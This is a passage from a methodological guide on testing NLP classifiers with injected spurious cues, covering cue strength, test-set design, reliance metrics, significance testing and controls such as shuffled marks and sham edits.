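At a strength of 1.0, every marked text has the matching label. If the labels are also correct and the words are clear, "follow the words" and "follow the mark" both fit the training data perfectly, so a model that follows the mark makes no errors on that data. Nothing in the data indicates which rule the experimenter intended.

Such an experiment can still show which feature a model prefers, usually the more available one, as Hermann and colleagues found. But it doesn't show that the model ignored evidence against the mark, because there wasn't any. At a strength of 0.9, by contrast, 1,000 of the 10,000 SST-2 items are counterexamples.

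Adding the mark to only some texts does not fully resolve the ambiguity. The model must learn from the words to classify the unmarked texts, but it can still fit all the training data by following the mark when there is one and the words otherwise.

A perfect cue is useful when the experimenter wants the model to use it, for example to test whether an explanation tool can find it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a design in which the cue determines the label. In its sentiment version, the researchers inserted two made-up tokens in random order into a random review and set the label according to that order. With balanced data, the label contradicts the words in about half of these reviews, so only the tokens predict it. The researchers also put single tokens into some of the ordinary reviews without changing their labels. Otherwise, the model might have treated the altered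 reviews differently just because they contained a strange token.

### Three ways to tie a cue to a label

Two cues can predict the label equally strongly even if different processes produce them. Grunenwald and colleagues compared three such processes, each with two training environments and a test set in which the cue is misleading.

| Source of the link | What the parameter measures | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
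|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label generates the cue | Chance that the cue matches the recorded label | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A hidden common cause | Chance that the cue differs from the hidden factor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Selection | Share of aligned examples | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

**The label generates the cue.** A website that automatically added "Recommended!" to every favourable review would create this kind of link. The pseudocode above works the same way. So does the method of Grunenwald and colleagues, who inserted class words before function words. They used "moon" and "sun" for the two classes of Amazon book reviews, "pine" and "ash" for film genres, and "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" for AG News. They describe these words as neutral, but colours are a slightly risky choice for AG News because they already appear in its stories, in names such as the Boston Red Sox.

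A hidden factor can influence both the label and the cue. For example, if reviews come from two websites, and one has generous annotators and strips final full stops, missing full stops would be correlated with positive labels, although neither causes the other.

Grunenwald and colleagues gave each text a hidden class, which was the true class for half of the texts and drawn at random for the other half. When the hidden class differed from the true class, they replaced the recorded label with the hidden class 80% of the time for the Amazon reviews and AG News, and 50% of the time for the film genres. They chose the inserted word according to the hidden class, with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.

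These parameters set the cue strength indirectly. On AG News, the hidden factor changes 30% of the labels, so even a perfect reader of the articles would match only 70% of them. The inserted word matches about 92% in one environment and 84% in the other. On the film genres, the hidden factor changes only 12.5% of the labels, so a perfect reader would match 87.5%. The word does no better, matching about 87% and 80%. Hidden causes therefore add label noise, and the amount differs between datasets. This fits the results for standard training, whose accuracy dropped most on AG News and least on the film genres when the cue became misleading.

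A hidden cause can also produce a harmful cue that the strength formula does not detect. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of the coloured digits in which the colour depends on whether the label has been flipped. Colour alone barely predicts the label there, so counting how often each colour occurs with each label would not reveal the problem. Combined with the digit, however, colour raises the achievable accuracy from 75% to 90% in one training environment, because it indicates when to give the opposite of the usual answer. In the test data, where colour is wrong about the flips 90% of the time, the same rule scores 10%.

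**Selection makes examples in which the cue and the label agree more likely to enter the dataset.** This links the cue to the label without changing any text or label. The coin-toss suffixes in the earlier work by Veitch and colleagues are an example with an injected cue.

Grunenwald and colleagues selected texts by features the texts already had. For the Amazon data, where the task is to predict whether readers found a review helpful, they favoured helpful reviews with high star ratings and unhelpful ones with low ratings. For AG News, they sorted articles by length into four equal groups and favoured the shortest group for World, the second for Sports, the third for Business and the longest for Sci/Tech. For film genres, they favoured long romance descriptions and short thriller ones.

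Selection discards data. If a coin toss assigns the cue to 10,000 balanced texts, about 5,000 are aligned. Reaching a strength of 0.9 means keeping all of these but only 556 of the others, so nearly half of the dataset is lost. Selecting on an existing feature also creates a problem that a coin-toss cue avoids, because existing features are often correlated with others. For example, star ratings go with praise and complaints, and longer articles contain more of almost every kind of word.

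Testing a training method under all three processes can show whether it works under only one. In this study, IRM outperformed standard training under each process and on each dataset when the cues were misleading.

### Choosing a range of strengths

Testing a single cue strength shows the cue's effect only at that strength. Eshuijs and colleagues criticise earlier work with injected cues for covering only extreme cases, which limits what it can show about the effect of a shortcut. The table gives some possible values for a balanced two-class dataset in which every text gets a mark.

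| Strength | Conflicting texts per 10,000 | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 3,000 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

The same increase in strength adds more information about the label when the cue is already strong. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.12 bits, while going from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 0.72. An experimenter who expects a sharp change near 1.0 should test more values there. The change may be even sharper because a stronger correlation can also make a cue easier to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability to the model rose with its correlation with the label.

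The value 0.5 belongs in the range as a control. At this value, the texts contain the same marks as at the other values, but the marks are unrelated to the label, so any loss of accuracy must come from the edits themselves.

The next value to find is the cue strength at which the cue and the words predict the recorded label equally well. The experimenter can estimate it by training the same model on texts without the cue and measuring its accuracy on held-out texts with the same level of label noise. If that accuracy is 94%, the two are equal at a strength of about 0.94, so strengths of 0.8 and 0.9 are below this point and 0.99 is above it. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers it to about 0.76.

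Heavy reliance on the cue suggests bias only below the crossing point. Hermann and colleagues measure a model's bias as its reliance on the cue minus that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, and above the crossing point the best classifier also relies mainly on the cue.

Methods such as IRM need at least two training environments with different cue strengths, so the experimenter must also choose how far apart to set them. Standard training pools the environments, so two of equal size with strengths of 0.7 and 0.9 give a pooled strength of 0.8. To study the effect of the difference alone, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the average at 0.85 and moved the two values apart, for example to 0.75 and 0.95. Raising only one value would also have strengthened the pooled cue.

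Prevalence should stay fixed while strength varies, for the same reason. A natural shortcut may also be weaker and rarer than the usual injected cue, which has a strength of 0.9 and appears in every text, so it is worth running at least one low-prevalence condition. The clearest way to report the settings is a table that counts the training texts with each combination of label and cue. Readers can use those counts to calculate the strength, the prevalence and the accuracy of the cue alone, whichever definition the paper uses.

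## Building the test sets and measuring reliance

After training a classifier on text with an injected cue, researchers test it on sentences where the cue points to the correct label, points to the wrong one, or is missing. The table shows the four usual test sets for a pair of punctuation marks that match the label in 90% of the training texts.

| Test set | How often the mark matches the label | What the accuracy shows |
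|---|---|---|
| Matched | 90% | How well the classifier does on text like its training data |
| Clean | No marks | How well it does without the cue |
| Randomised | 50% | How well it does when the marks are there but uninformative |
| Reversed | 10% | How well it does when the marks usually mislead |

Matched accuracy minus clean accuracy is the drop in accuracy when the cue is removed, and clean accuracy minus reversed accuracy is the further drop when the cue points to the wrong label. A classifier that has also learned a lot from the words may lose little accuracy when the cue is removed but much more when it is wrong.

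Researchers have less choice in how they build test sets when shortcuts occur naturally than when they inject them. Wang and Culotta split their test data into sentences where a word such as "Spielberg" should help the classifier and sentences where the word should mislead it, so they needed enough negative sentences that already mentioned him.

### Getting the test text right

If a full stop is the cue for positive reviews, the experimenter has to strip the final punctuation from the clean test set too. Otherwise the full stops already in most SST-2 sentences would push the classifier towards labelling negative sentences as positive.

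If every training text had a mark, stripping the marks from the test texts may lower accuracy simply because the classifier has never seen unmarked text. Leaving some training texts unmarked avoids this, as does replacing the cue with a neutral substitute. Eshuijs and colleagues kept the original actor's name in the film reviews they used for comparison, so every version of a review contained a name.

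A randomised test set also keeps the cue in the text. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes one for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the original training data, the phrase "nobody is" predicted the label with a probability of 1.00. Adding rewritten examples with a different label lowered this to 0.50 in the new set. But the additions also reduced the "neither" class to a sixth of the examples and increased the other two to about 42% each. Always guessing one of the larger classes would score about 42%, compared with 33% if the three classes were equal.

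Accuracy on a randomised test set can hide a model's reliance on a cue, because the accuracy gained when the cue matches the label offsets the accuracy lost when it conflicts. When Grunenwald and colleagues pooled all versions of their actor-name test reviews, standard training scored higher than a strict form of IRM (73.9% against 70.4%), even though it scored about ten points lower on reviews with a misleading name.

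Reversed test sets come in two forms. Some researchers swap the marks, so that a mark that was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time. Others make every mark wrong, as Grunenwald and colleagues did. The choice affects the size of the result. Take a balanced two-class test with cue strength *s*, and let *A* be the accuracy on aligned examples and *C* the accuracy on conflicting ones. Then

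matched accuracy = *sA* + (1 − *s*)*C*

reversed accuracy = (1 − *s*)*A* + *sC*

difference = (2*s* − 1)(*A* − *C*).

The difference is 80% of *A* − *C* at a strength of 0.9 but only 40% at 0.7, so the same classifier would seem half as reliant on the cue. Dividing the difference by 2*s* − 1 makes the two results comparable.

With more than two classes, the experimenter must also choose which wrong cue to use. Each AG News item has three possible wrong marks, and a mark for Business may mislead a classifier more easily on a World story than on a Sports story. Drawing the wrong mark at random averages over these differences. Zhou and colleagues instead used fixed pairs in one of their beer-review experiments, where the cue was a second review about the beer's aroma. In the reversed set, a beer rated 0.4 for palate got an aroma review rated 0.8, and vice versa.

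Zhou and colleagues reversed the insertion rates for the word "honestly" in one test set, so that it appeared in every one-star review and no five-star review. The rate for three-star reviews stayed at 50%. If the five ratings are equally common, the insertion rate changes by only 60 percentage points on average, so the measured drop probably understates the effect of switching the cue in every review. They also used the full insertion rates in the test text for models trained on a weaker cue. This lets them compare all the models on the same kind of text, but the "normal" test set doesn't match the training data of the weaker-cue models.

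### Four measures of reliance

Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's prediction for an unmarked sentence *x*, and let *x*⁻ be the same sentence with a conflicting mark. Acc is accuracy, *y* is the correct label, *c* is the cue and *N* is the number of classes.

reliance gap = Acc(matched) − Acc(reversed)

worst-group accuracy = the minimum of Acc(*y*, *c*) over all combinations of *y* and *c*

flip rate = the share of sentences for which *f*(*x*⁻) ≠ *f*(*x*)

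anti-correlated accuracy change = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵧ* [Acc(clean, *y*) − Acc(conflicting, *y*)]

Eshuijs and colleagues introduced the last measure, ACAC, which is the average loss of accuracy when a conflicting cue replaces the neutral text, with each class weighted equally. The flip rate could also use aligned cues, but the definition here uses conflicting ones so that the two measures are comparable.

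The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for four classifiers, A to D, on three versions of the same test sentences. The classifiers were trained on balanced data in which a full stop usually marked a positive sentence and an exclamation mark a negative one, both with a strength of 0.9.

| Classifier (invented) | Positive, no mark | Positive, aligned | Positive, conflicting | Negative, no mark | Negative, aligned | Negative, conflicting |
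|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 96 | 70 | 90 | 96 | 70 |
| B | 68 | 69 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| C | 80 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 74 | 90 | 64 | 74 | 90 | 64 |

These accuracies determine everything in the next table except the flip rates, which are also invented.

| Classifier (invented) | Matched | Clean | Randomised | Reversed | Reliance gap | Worst group | Flip rate | ACAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
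| A | 93.4 | 90 | 83 | 72.6 | 20.8 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 68.8 | 68 | 68 | 67.2 | 1.6 | 67 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| D | 87.4 | 74 | 77 | 66.6 | 20.8 | 64 | 10 | 10 |

Classifier A has the highest worst-group accuracy, but also the highest flip rate and ACAC. This is possible because worst-group accuracy depends on how much a classifier has learned from the words as well as on how much it relies on the cue. A conflicting mark lowers A's accuracy from 90% to 70%, which is still higher than the accuracy of B, which the marks barely affect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes worst-group accuracy as an indication of performance when the test data come mostly from the hardest group. For such data, A is the better choice, although B relies less on the marks.

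A and D have the same reliance gap, but A's ACAC is twice as high. The gap combines what a classifier gains from aligned marks with what it loses to conflicting ones, while ACAC measures only the loss. Without marks, A is already right 90% of the time, so aligned marks can't add much. D makes more mistakes, so aligned marks can correct more.

In this example, a conflicting mark changes 5% of B's predictions from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. B's flip rate is the sum of these changes, 9%, and its ACAC is the difference, 1 point. Flips in both directions suggest that many of B's predictions are borderline and that almost any small edit could change them.

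C shows how an average over classes can hide an effect. Either mark makes C more likely to predict "positive", which raises its accuracy on positive sentences by 15 points and lowers it on negative sentences by 15. The two changes cancel:

ACAC = ½ [(80 − 95) + (80 − 65)] = 0.

C has not learned which mark goes with which label, so a reliance gap of zero is correct in a sense, but adding a mark still changes 15% of its predictions. Grunenwald and colleagues found similar partial cancellation with a strict form of IRM. Misleading names lowered performance by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 on positive ones, for an ACAC of only 4.9. They recommend reporting the change for each class. Averaging the absolute changes would also work and would give C a score of 15.

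A cue can affect a classifier without changing any of its final labels, for example by lowering the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measured such changes for natural shortcuts. The researchers had a language model edit a suspected shortcut out of a text while preserving the meaning, then compared the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after. They counted the shortcut as used only if removing it lowered that probability by a statistically significant amount. BERT used nine of ten candidate shortcuts from a language inference dataset, while RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. This comparison is easier with an injected cue because the experimenter can simply delete it.

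### How many test sentences are enough

The test file in the widely used GLUE version of SST-2 has no labels, according to the documentation for MindSpore, a machine-learning library. Researchers who use this version therefore often test on its 872 validation sentences.

With a cue strength of 0.9, only about 87 of the 872 would be conflicting, or roughly 43 per class. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* examples, which is the typical size of the sampling error:

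standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

For a measured accuracy of 50% in one of these groups, the standard error is about 7.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

Stronger cues leave even fewer conflicting sentences. At a strength of 0.99, there would be about four per class. If a classifier got all four right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval for small samples. For four correct answers out of four, the 95% Wilson interval is 51% to 100%.

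Small groups also bias worst-group accuracy downwards, because the minimum tends to come from a group whose measured accuracy is below its true accuracy by chance. If true accuracy is 70% in both conflicting groups, each with about 43 sentences, the lower measured accuracy will average about 66%.

Making every version of every sentence solves this problem. The 872 validation sentences then provide 872 conflicting examples, about 436 per class, and the standard error at 50% accuracy falls from 7.6 points to 2.4. Eshuijs and colleagues made three versions of each of about 10,000 test reviews, one with the original actor's name and one with each of the two planted names.

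The experimenter doesn't need a separate matched set either. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) measures accuracy in each group and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the training data. In the example above, matched accuracy is 90% of the aligned accuracy plus 10% of the conflicting accuracy. Changing the weights gives the accuracy at any other cue strength.

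Three versions of 872 sentences make 2,616 test texts, but treating these as independent examples would make the standard errors too small. Using the same sentences in every version does make comparisons between versions more precise, because a sentence that is difficult in one version is usually difficult in the others. The standard error of classifier A's 20-point loss is about 1.4 points, whereas it would be about 1.9 if the two versions used separate sets of 872 sentences.

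To check whether such a difference could be chance, researchers can use McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for paired predictions. It uses only the sentences where one prediction is right and the other wrong. Let *b* be the number that a conflicting mark changes from right to wrong, and *c* the number it changes from wrong to right. The test statistic is

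χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For classifier B, *b* is about 44 and *c* about 35, so χ² is only 1.0. Its ACAC of 1 point could easily be chance. For classifier A, *b* is 174 and *c* is zero, so χ² is 174.

Pairing helps less when the difference between two good classifiers is small. Card and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1 point for experimenters to detect the improvement reliably with the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences. The improvements that papers claimed averaged only 0.57 points. With 872 sentences, the required difference would be larger. Adding test sentences doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, so the experimenter still has to train each classifier several times.

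### Measuring how easily a model learns a cue

The reliance gap depends on how useful the words are as well as on how easily a model can learn the cue. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, isolated the second factor by making the labels random:

1. Ignore the real labels and give each text a new label, 0 or 1, by chance.
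2. Inject a feature, such as typing errors, into training texts with label 1, each with a probability of *p*.
3. Train a classifier to predict the new labels.
4. Take the test texts with label 1, and subtract the classifier's accuracy without the feature from its accuracy with it.

The researchers call this difference learnability, and one version of the paper names the metric CENT. Because the labels are random, the words don't help predict them, and the classifier can do better than chance on new texts only by detecting the feature. If the experimenter had added typing errors to positive reviews instead, the errors would have appeared alongside words of praise, and the effects of the two would be hard to separate.

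When *p* is 1, every text with label 1 has the feature, and all the models learned to detect it almost perfectly. Differences appeared at lower values. The researchers tried eight values of *p*, down to 0.001, and averaged the results for each model and feature, using a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the low values. A high average means a model can learn the feature from few examples, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

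The experiments tested TextRNN, which is a recurrent network without pretraining, and three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The texts were IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and Quora question pairs, with 50,000 examples of each. The eight features included shuffled words, random capitals, doubled punctuation and "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with digits.

The researchers then trained the same models on normal texts with their real labels and added each feature only at test time. Models generally lost more accuracy from features they had learned easily in the random-label experiment. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, was −0.64 for IMDB, −0.82 for Yelp and −0.70 for Quora. Each figure comes from at most 32 combinations of model and feature, and Zhang, Pan and colleagues note that they did not show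 that the relationship is causal.

The same cue can be easier for some models to learn than for others. On IMDB, the average learnability of doubled punctuation was 2.05 for TextRNN but 1.35 for BERT and 1.09 for XLNet. It was the hardest of the eight features for both of these pretrained models to learn. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have seen doubled punctuation before, or that it has little effect on how their tokenizers split the text. They excluded the feature from the Yelp analysis because real reviews there already contain phrases such as "awesome!!", so its presence no longer identified the altered texts.

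## Ruling out other causes of an accuracy drop

Suppose a classifier trained on text with added punctuation marks scores 90% on unmarked sentences and 70% on the same sentences with misleading marks. It may have learned which mark goes with which label, but other things could have lowered its accuracy. A few extra training runs and checks can test for most of them.

### The text became unusual

An added mark or a string such as "zxq" may lower accuracy just by making a sentence unfamiliar to the model. If so, accuracy falls whether the mark points to the correct label or a wrong one, because the sentence is equally unfamiliar in both cases.

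A sham edit, which changes the text in a similar way without touching the feature under study, can show how much of the effect comes from editing alone. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) applies this control to models that predict whether a research paper will be accepted. Removing evidence from papers lowered one model's scores by 0.046 standard deviations on average, while removing neutral text lowered them by 0.040. Among papers with both edits, the difference between the two effects was small enough to be chance, so the drop after removing evidence does not show that the model takes evidence into account.

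### The same marks, placed at random

The most informative control keeps the marks in the training data but breaks their link to the label:

1. Take the altered training set and shuffle the marks among the texts. Each mark is as common as before but now matches the label only by chance.
2. Train a second model on this set, with the same settings and random seeds as the first.
3. Test both models on the same sentences, without marks, with aligned marks and with conflicting marks.

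The marks appear equally often in both models' training data, so they are equally familiar to both. Only the correlation between marks and labels differs. A third model, trained on clean text and tested on text with the marks, shows how the marks affect a model that could not have learned that correlation.

The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for the three models.

| Training text (invented results) | No mark | Aligned mark | Conflicting mark |
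|---|---|---|---|
| Marks match the label 90% of the time | 90 | 96 | 70 |
| Same marks, placed at random | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| No marks | 91 | 87 | 89 |

The effect of the correlation is the first model's loss from conflicting marks minus the second model's loss:

(90 − 70) − (89 − 88) = 19 points.

If the second model's accuracy had also dropped to 70%, the correlation would explain almost none of the loss. The third model's accuracy falls with either mark, which suggests that unfamiliar text lowers it by about 3 points. Comparing the first model only with the third would mix the effect of the correlation with the effect of having seen marks in training.

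The two training sets should be the same in every other way, including any flipped labels. If the experimenter created the correlation by selecting texts, the control set should be a random selection of the same size. Otherwise, the models will also differ in how much data they were trained on.

Random placement can still leave a small correlation between a cue and the label. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) derives a lower bound on the expected number of uninformative tokens that will correlate with a label by chance in a finite dataset. The correlation is negligible for a pair of marks shuffled among 10,000 balanced texts, because the share of texts whose mark matches the label has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. For a name that occurs in 25 reviews, the share of those reviews with a given label has a standard deviation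 of ten points. With rare cues, it is safer to give each class exactly the same share of texts with the cue.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) made a similar comparison with features that already occur in reviews. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property such as sentiment from a language model's internal representation of a text. One feature was whether the reviewer used words such as "I" and "my". These words were about equally common in negative and positive Amazon reviews (66% and 68%).

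Klein resampled the training reviews so that use of the first person matched the sentiment label in either 50% or 90% of them. A language model then edited test reviews to add or remove the first person, for example by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". After training on the 90% set, the edit typically moved a probe's sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap between the average scores of positive and negative reviews. This shift was 11 to 16 percentage points larger than after training on the 50% set, so nearly all of it came from the correlation in the training data.

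### The cue has a meaning of its own

The model may have associated exclamation marks with enthusiasm before the experiment began. One sign of this is that a model trained on clean text responds differently to the two marks. In the invented table, that model scores 2 points higher with conflicting marks than with aligned ones, so its earlier association is the opposite of the planted one. Another sign is that the result changes when the experimenter swaps which mark goes with which label.

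Klein also tested negation, which does carry some information about sentiment. Words such as "not" and "never" occurred in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. After training at 90%, editing the negation moved the sentiment scores by 5% to 6% of the gap, much less than editing the first person did.

In the 50% control, the edits moved the scores in the opposite direction, mainly when they removed a negation. Klein suggests that replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the opinion stronger, so the review seems more negative even without the negation. Relative to this control, the correlation added 9 to 11 points, so the cue's own meaning had hidden about half of its learned effect.

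### Rewriting changed the true label

If an edit turns a favourable review into a lukewarm one, a classifier that gives it a lower rating is right, but its answer counts as an error. When this happens, people who see only the edited text assign a different label from the original. An edit to the final punctuation mark is unlikely to change the correct label, but the risk is serious when a language model rewrites the whole text.

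Asking a language model to paraphrase a sentence can change its meaning. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, according to another language model whose ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings. Most models increased certainty more often than they reduced it. In a review, changing "may be worth seeing" to "is worth seeing" could raise the rating the text implies by a star.

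A human audit can put an upper limit on how much of an accuracy drop is due to edits that changed the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. A 6% rate of changed labels could explain at most 6 points of lost accuracy, but with a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that even an edit that keeps the label cannot hold every other property of the text fixed.

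Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, checked rewriting in more detail. They used the language model Llama 3 8B to plant cues in datasets of true and false news and social media posts. The model rewrote texts to be positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in wording. It also rewrote them as if the author were young or old, or male or female.

Wan and colleagues first checked whether the rewriting had added the intended property. For wording, they measured how common the words were in a large text collection. For sentiment, they used a separate classifier. They also showed three experts pairs of rewritten texts, 50 for each property tested, and asked, for example, which version had the more complex wording. They measured agreement with the intended answer using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.96 to 1.00 for wording and 0.74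 to 0.88 for tone, but close to zero for age and gender. Detectors lost little accuracy with the age and gender cues, but this is weak evidence that they resist such cues, because the rewriting may not have added them.

The second check tested whether the rewrites kept the original facts. The experts judged whether the two texts in a pair described the same fact, for 100 pairs of original and rewritten texts and 100 pairs of unrelated texts. Their average accuracy was 91.2%. Unrelated texts are easy to tell apart, so most of the errors could have been on the rewritten pairs. If all of them were, the experts saw different facts in about 18% of the rewrites.

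Wan and colleagues also report that rewritten texts were much more similar to their originals than to randomly chosen texts. This is a weak test of whether meaning was preserved, because deleting "not" from a sentence hardly changes its similarity score. They acknowledge that prompting for more convincing text sometimes introduced fabricated details, and that prompting for a news item based on a sentence introduced many.

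Finally, they trained and tested detectors on rewritten texts that had no planted link to the label. On the FakeNews dataset, the accuracy of a detector named CATCH fell from 92.7% on the original texts to an average of 59.0% with the general rewriting prompts, though they describe the changes in accuracy as minor. The rewriting may have altered the facts or removed stylistic clues that the detector relied on, and either would mean that it changed more than the intended property.

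The main result holds despite these gaps. With misleading word choice, a BERT-based detector averaged 7% accuracy across the datasets, whereas damaged text should push accuracy on a two-class task towards 50%. But the size of the smaller drops is uncertain. A better check would be to have people label the rewritten texts without seeing the originals, and to report their accuracy separately for each class and each kind of rewriting.

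### The cue correlates with length or source

A model may appear to use a planted writing style when it is really using text length, because formal rewrites are often longer than casual ones. Length can itself be a cue, and Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately made it one for AG News. A sign of this problem is that a simple classifier given only each text's length, or only its source, predicts the label better than chance.

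Source problems arise when the experimenter processes the classes differently. If a language model rewrites only the negative reviews, its typical phrasing becomes a second cue. Wan and colleagues avoided this by rewriting both true and false items. However, Llama 3 often refused to rewrite misinformation when told to adopt an author's age or gender, and returned a message that the passage contained misinformation. Any such refusals left in the data would reveal the label.

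Experimenters can fix this by putting every text through the same steps, including texts that get no cue, and then comparing lengths across all combinations of label and cue. If the lengths still differ, they can select texts of similar length or add neutral filler.

### Near-duplicates in the training and test data

A model may label a test sentence correctly because it has memorised the label of a very similar training sentence. If the matched test set contains more of these near-duplicates than the reversed set, accuracy will be higher on the matched set even if the model ignores the cue. Near-duplicates can also hide reliance on the cue, because the model may use the memorised label and answer correctly even when the cue is misleading.

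*Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) measured the overlap between training and test data in several datasets, including SST-2. A fine-tuned BERT model scored 85.0% on the test sentences least similar to the training data and 96.8% on the most similar ones, but these groups contained only about 20 and 64 sentences. Across four equal groups ordered by similarity, accuracy ranged only from 92.8% to 94.1% and did not rise steadily.

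Their similarity measure counts shared words and ignores very common ones, so it treats "good movie ." and "it 's still not a good movie." as identical, although the first is positive and the second negative. A person therefore still needs to check the matches that an automatic search for duplicates finds.

How the data is split can matter much more. In AIMed, a dataset for finding protein interactions, several examples often come from the same document. Elangovan and colleagues found that the F1 score of BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, fell from 77.9 to 64.4 when they kept all examples from a document in the same split instead of splitting at random.

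The GLUE version of SST-2 has a similar problem, because most of its training items are phrases cut from longer sentences. If an experimenter sets aside a random tenth of them for testing, pieces of the same sentence will probably end up in both the training and test sets. All phrases from a sentence should go in the same set, as should all versions of a sentence with different cues.

### Tuning on data that contain the cue

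Experimenters usually choose settings such as the learning rate and the length of training by accuracy on validation data. If these data contain the cue, this choice favours models that use it, and part of the measured drop comes from the tuning. A sign of this problem is that reliance on the cue changes a lot when the experimenter tunes on different validation data.

Wan and colleagues selected detectors using validation data that contained the same cue as the training data. For one detector and dataset, they show that accuracy on the reversed test set fell as training continued. Validation accuracy reveals little of this drop when the cue still points to the correct label in the validation data.

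Klein tested how the method of choosing a probe affects its reliance on a spurious cue. In one experiment, probes predicted whether restaurant reviews praised the service, and in the training data the opinion of the food usually matched the opinion of the service. For one of the two language models, when Klein chose the probe with the best ordinary accuracy, editing only the food opinion moved the service score by 69% of the gap between the classes. Choosing the probe by its performance on reviews where the two opinions conflicted reduced this to 54%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The choice of probe therefore matters, but most of the reliance on the food opinion remained in this experiment.

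The simplest control is to tune twice, once on validation data that matches the training data and once on data where the cue is random, and report both results. Tuning on the second set requires knowing what the cue is, which people training ordinary classifiers often don't. Neither validation set should share sentences with the test data.

### One template is only one choice

Experimenters also make arbitrary choices about wording. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested how much these choices affect measurements of gender bias. They made seemingly harmless changes to two benchmarks and compared several models.

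In WinoGender, a model decides which person a pronoun refers to. For example, if an engineer tells a client that he must pay on time in future, the model decides whether "he" is the engineer or the client. The bias score is the share of sentences where the model's answer changes when a male pronoun is swapped for a female one. When Selvam and colleagues added a description such as "who was cruel" after the occupation, the score for UnifiedQA, a large question-answering model, rose from 15.4% to 25.5%.

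The ranking of models changed too. A small version of UnifiedQA and a model based on SpanBERT both had bias scores of 5.8% on the original sentences. With a neutral clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after the occupation, the SpanBERT model seemed less biased than UnifiedQA (4.5% against 5.5%). With the clause after the other person, it seemed more biased (10.3% against 8.0%).

The second benchmark, BiasNLI, has sentence pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The correct answer is "neutral", because the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so a higher share of neutral answers means less bias. When Selvam and colleagues put "did not buy" in both sentences, the neutral share fell from 41.6% to 13.4% for an older model, ELMo-DA, and rose from 15.3% to 20.0% for a version of RoBERTa, which reversed their order. They call ELMo-DA's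 change a reduction in bias, but by their own definition it is an increase. When they used random samples of a tenth of the 164 occupations, three of the models had overlapping scores, so their order depended on the sample.

Some of the changes were small. Replacing words with synonyms raised SpanBERT's WinoGender score by 2.1 points, a net change of five out of 240 sentence pairs. Not every replacement was a true synonym. For example, one changed flossing to avoid gum disease into brushing to avoid cavities. But neither problem explains a 10-point rise or a 28-point fall.

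An injected cue such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo" is one of many possible templates for mentioning a place, and a training method that does best with it may not do best with "Greetings from Tokyo". Adding test reviews makes the result for one template more precise but gives no information about other templates. To draw conclusions about place names in general, an experimenter needs to test several templates and should report the result for each.

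### Random seeds and variation between runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different classifiers, because training starts from partly random parameters and presents the examples in random order. This variation is often much larger on misleading test sets than on ordinary ones. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with three random seeds for each method on a language inference dataset. One method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on ordinary test data but 2.87 points on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap between the two sentences. With three runs, the standard error of the HANS average is about 1.7 points, so a 2-point improvement could easily be chance.

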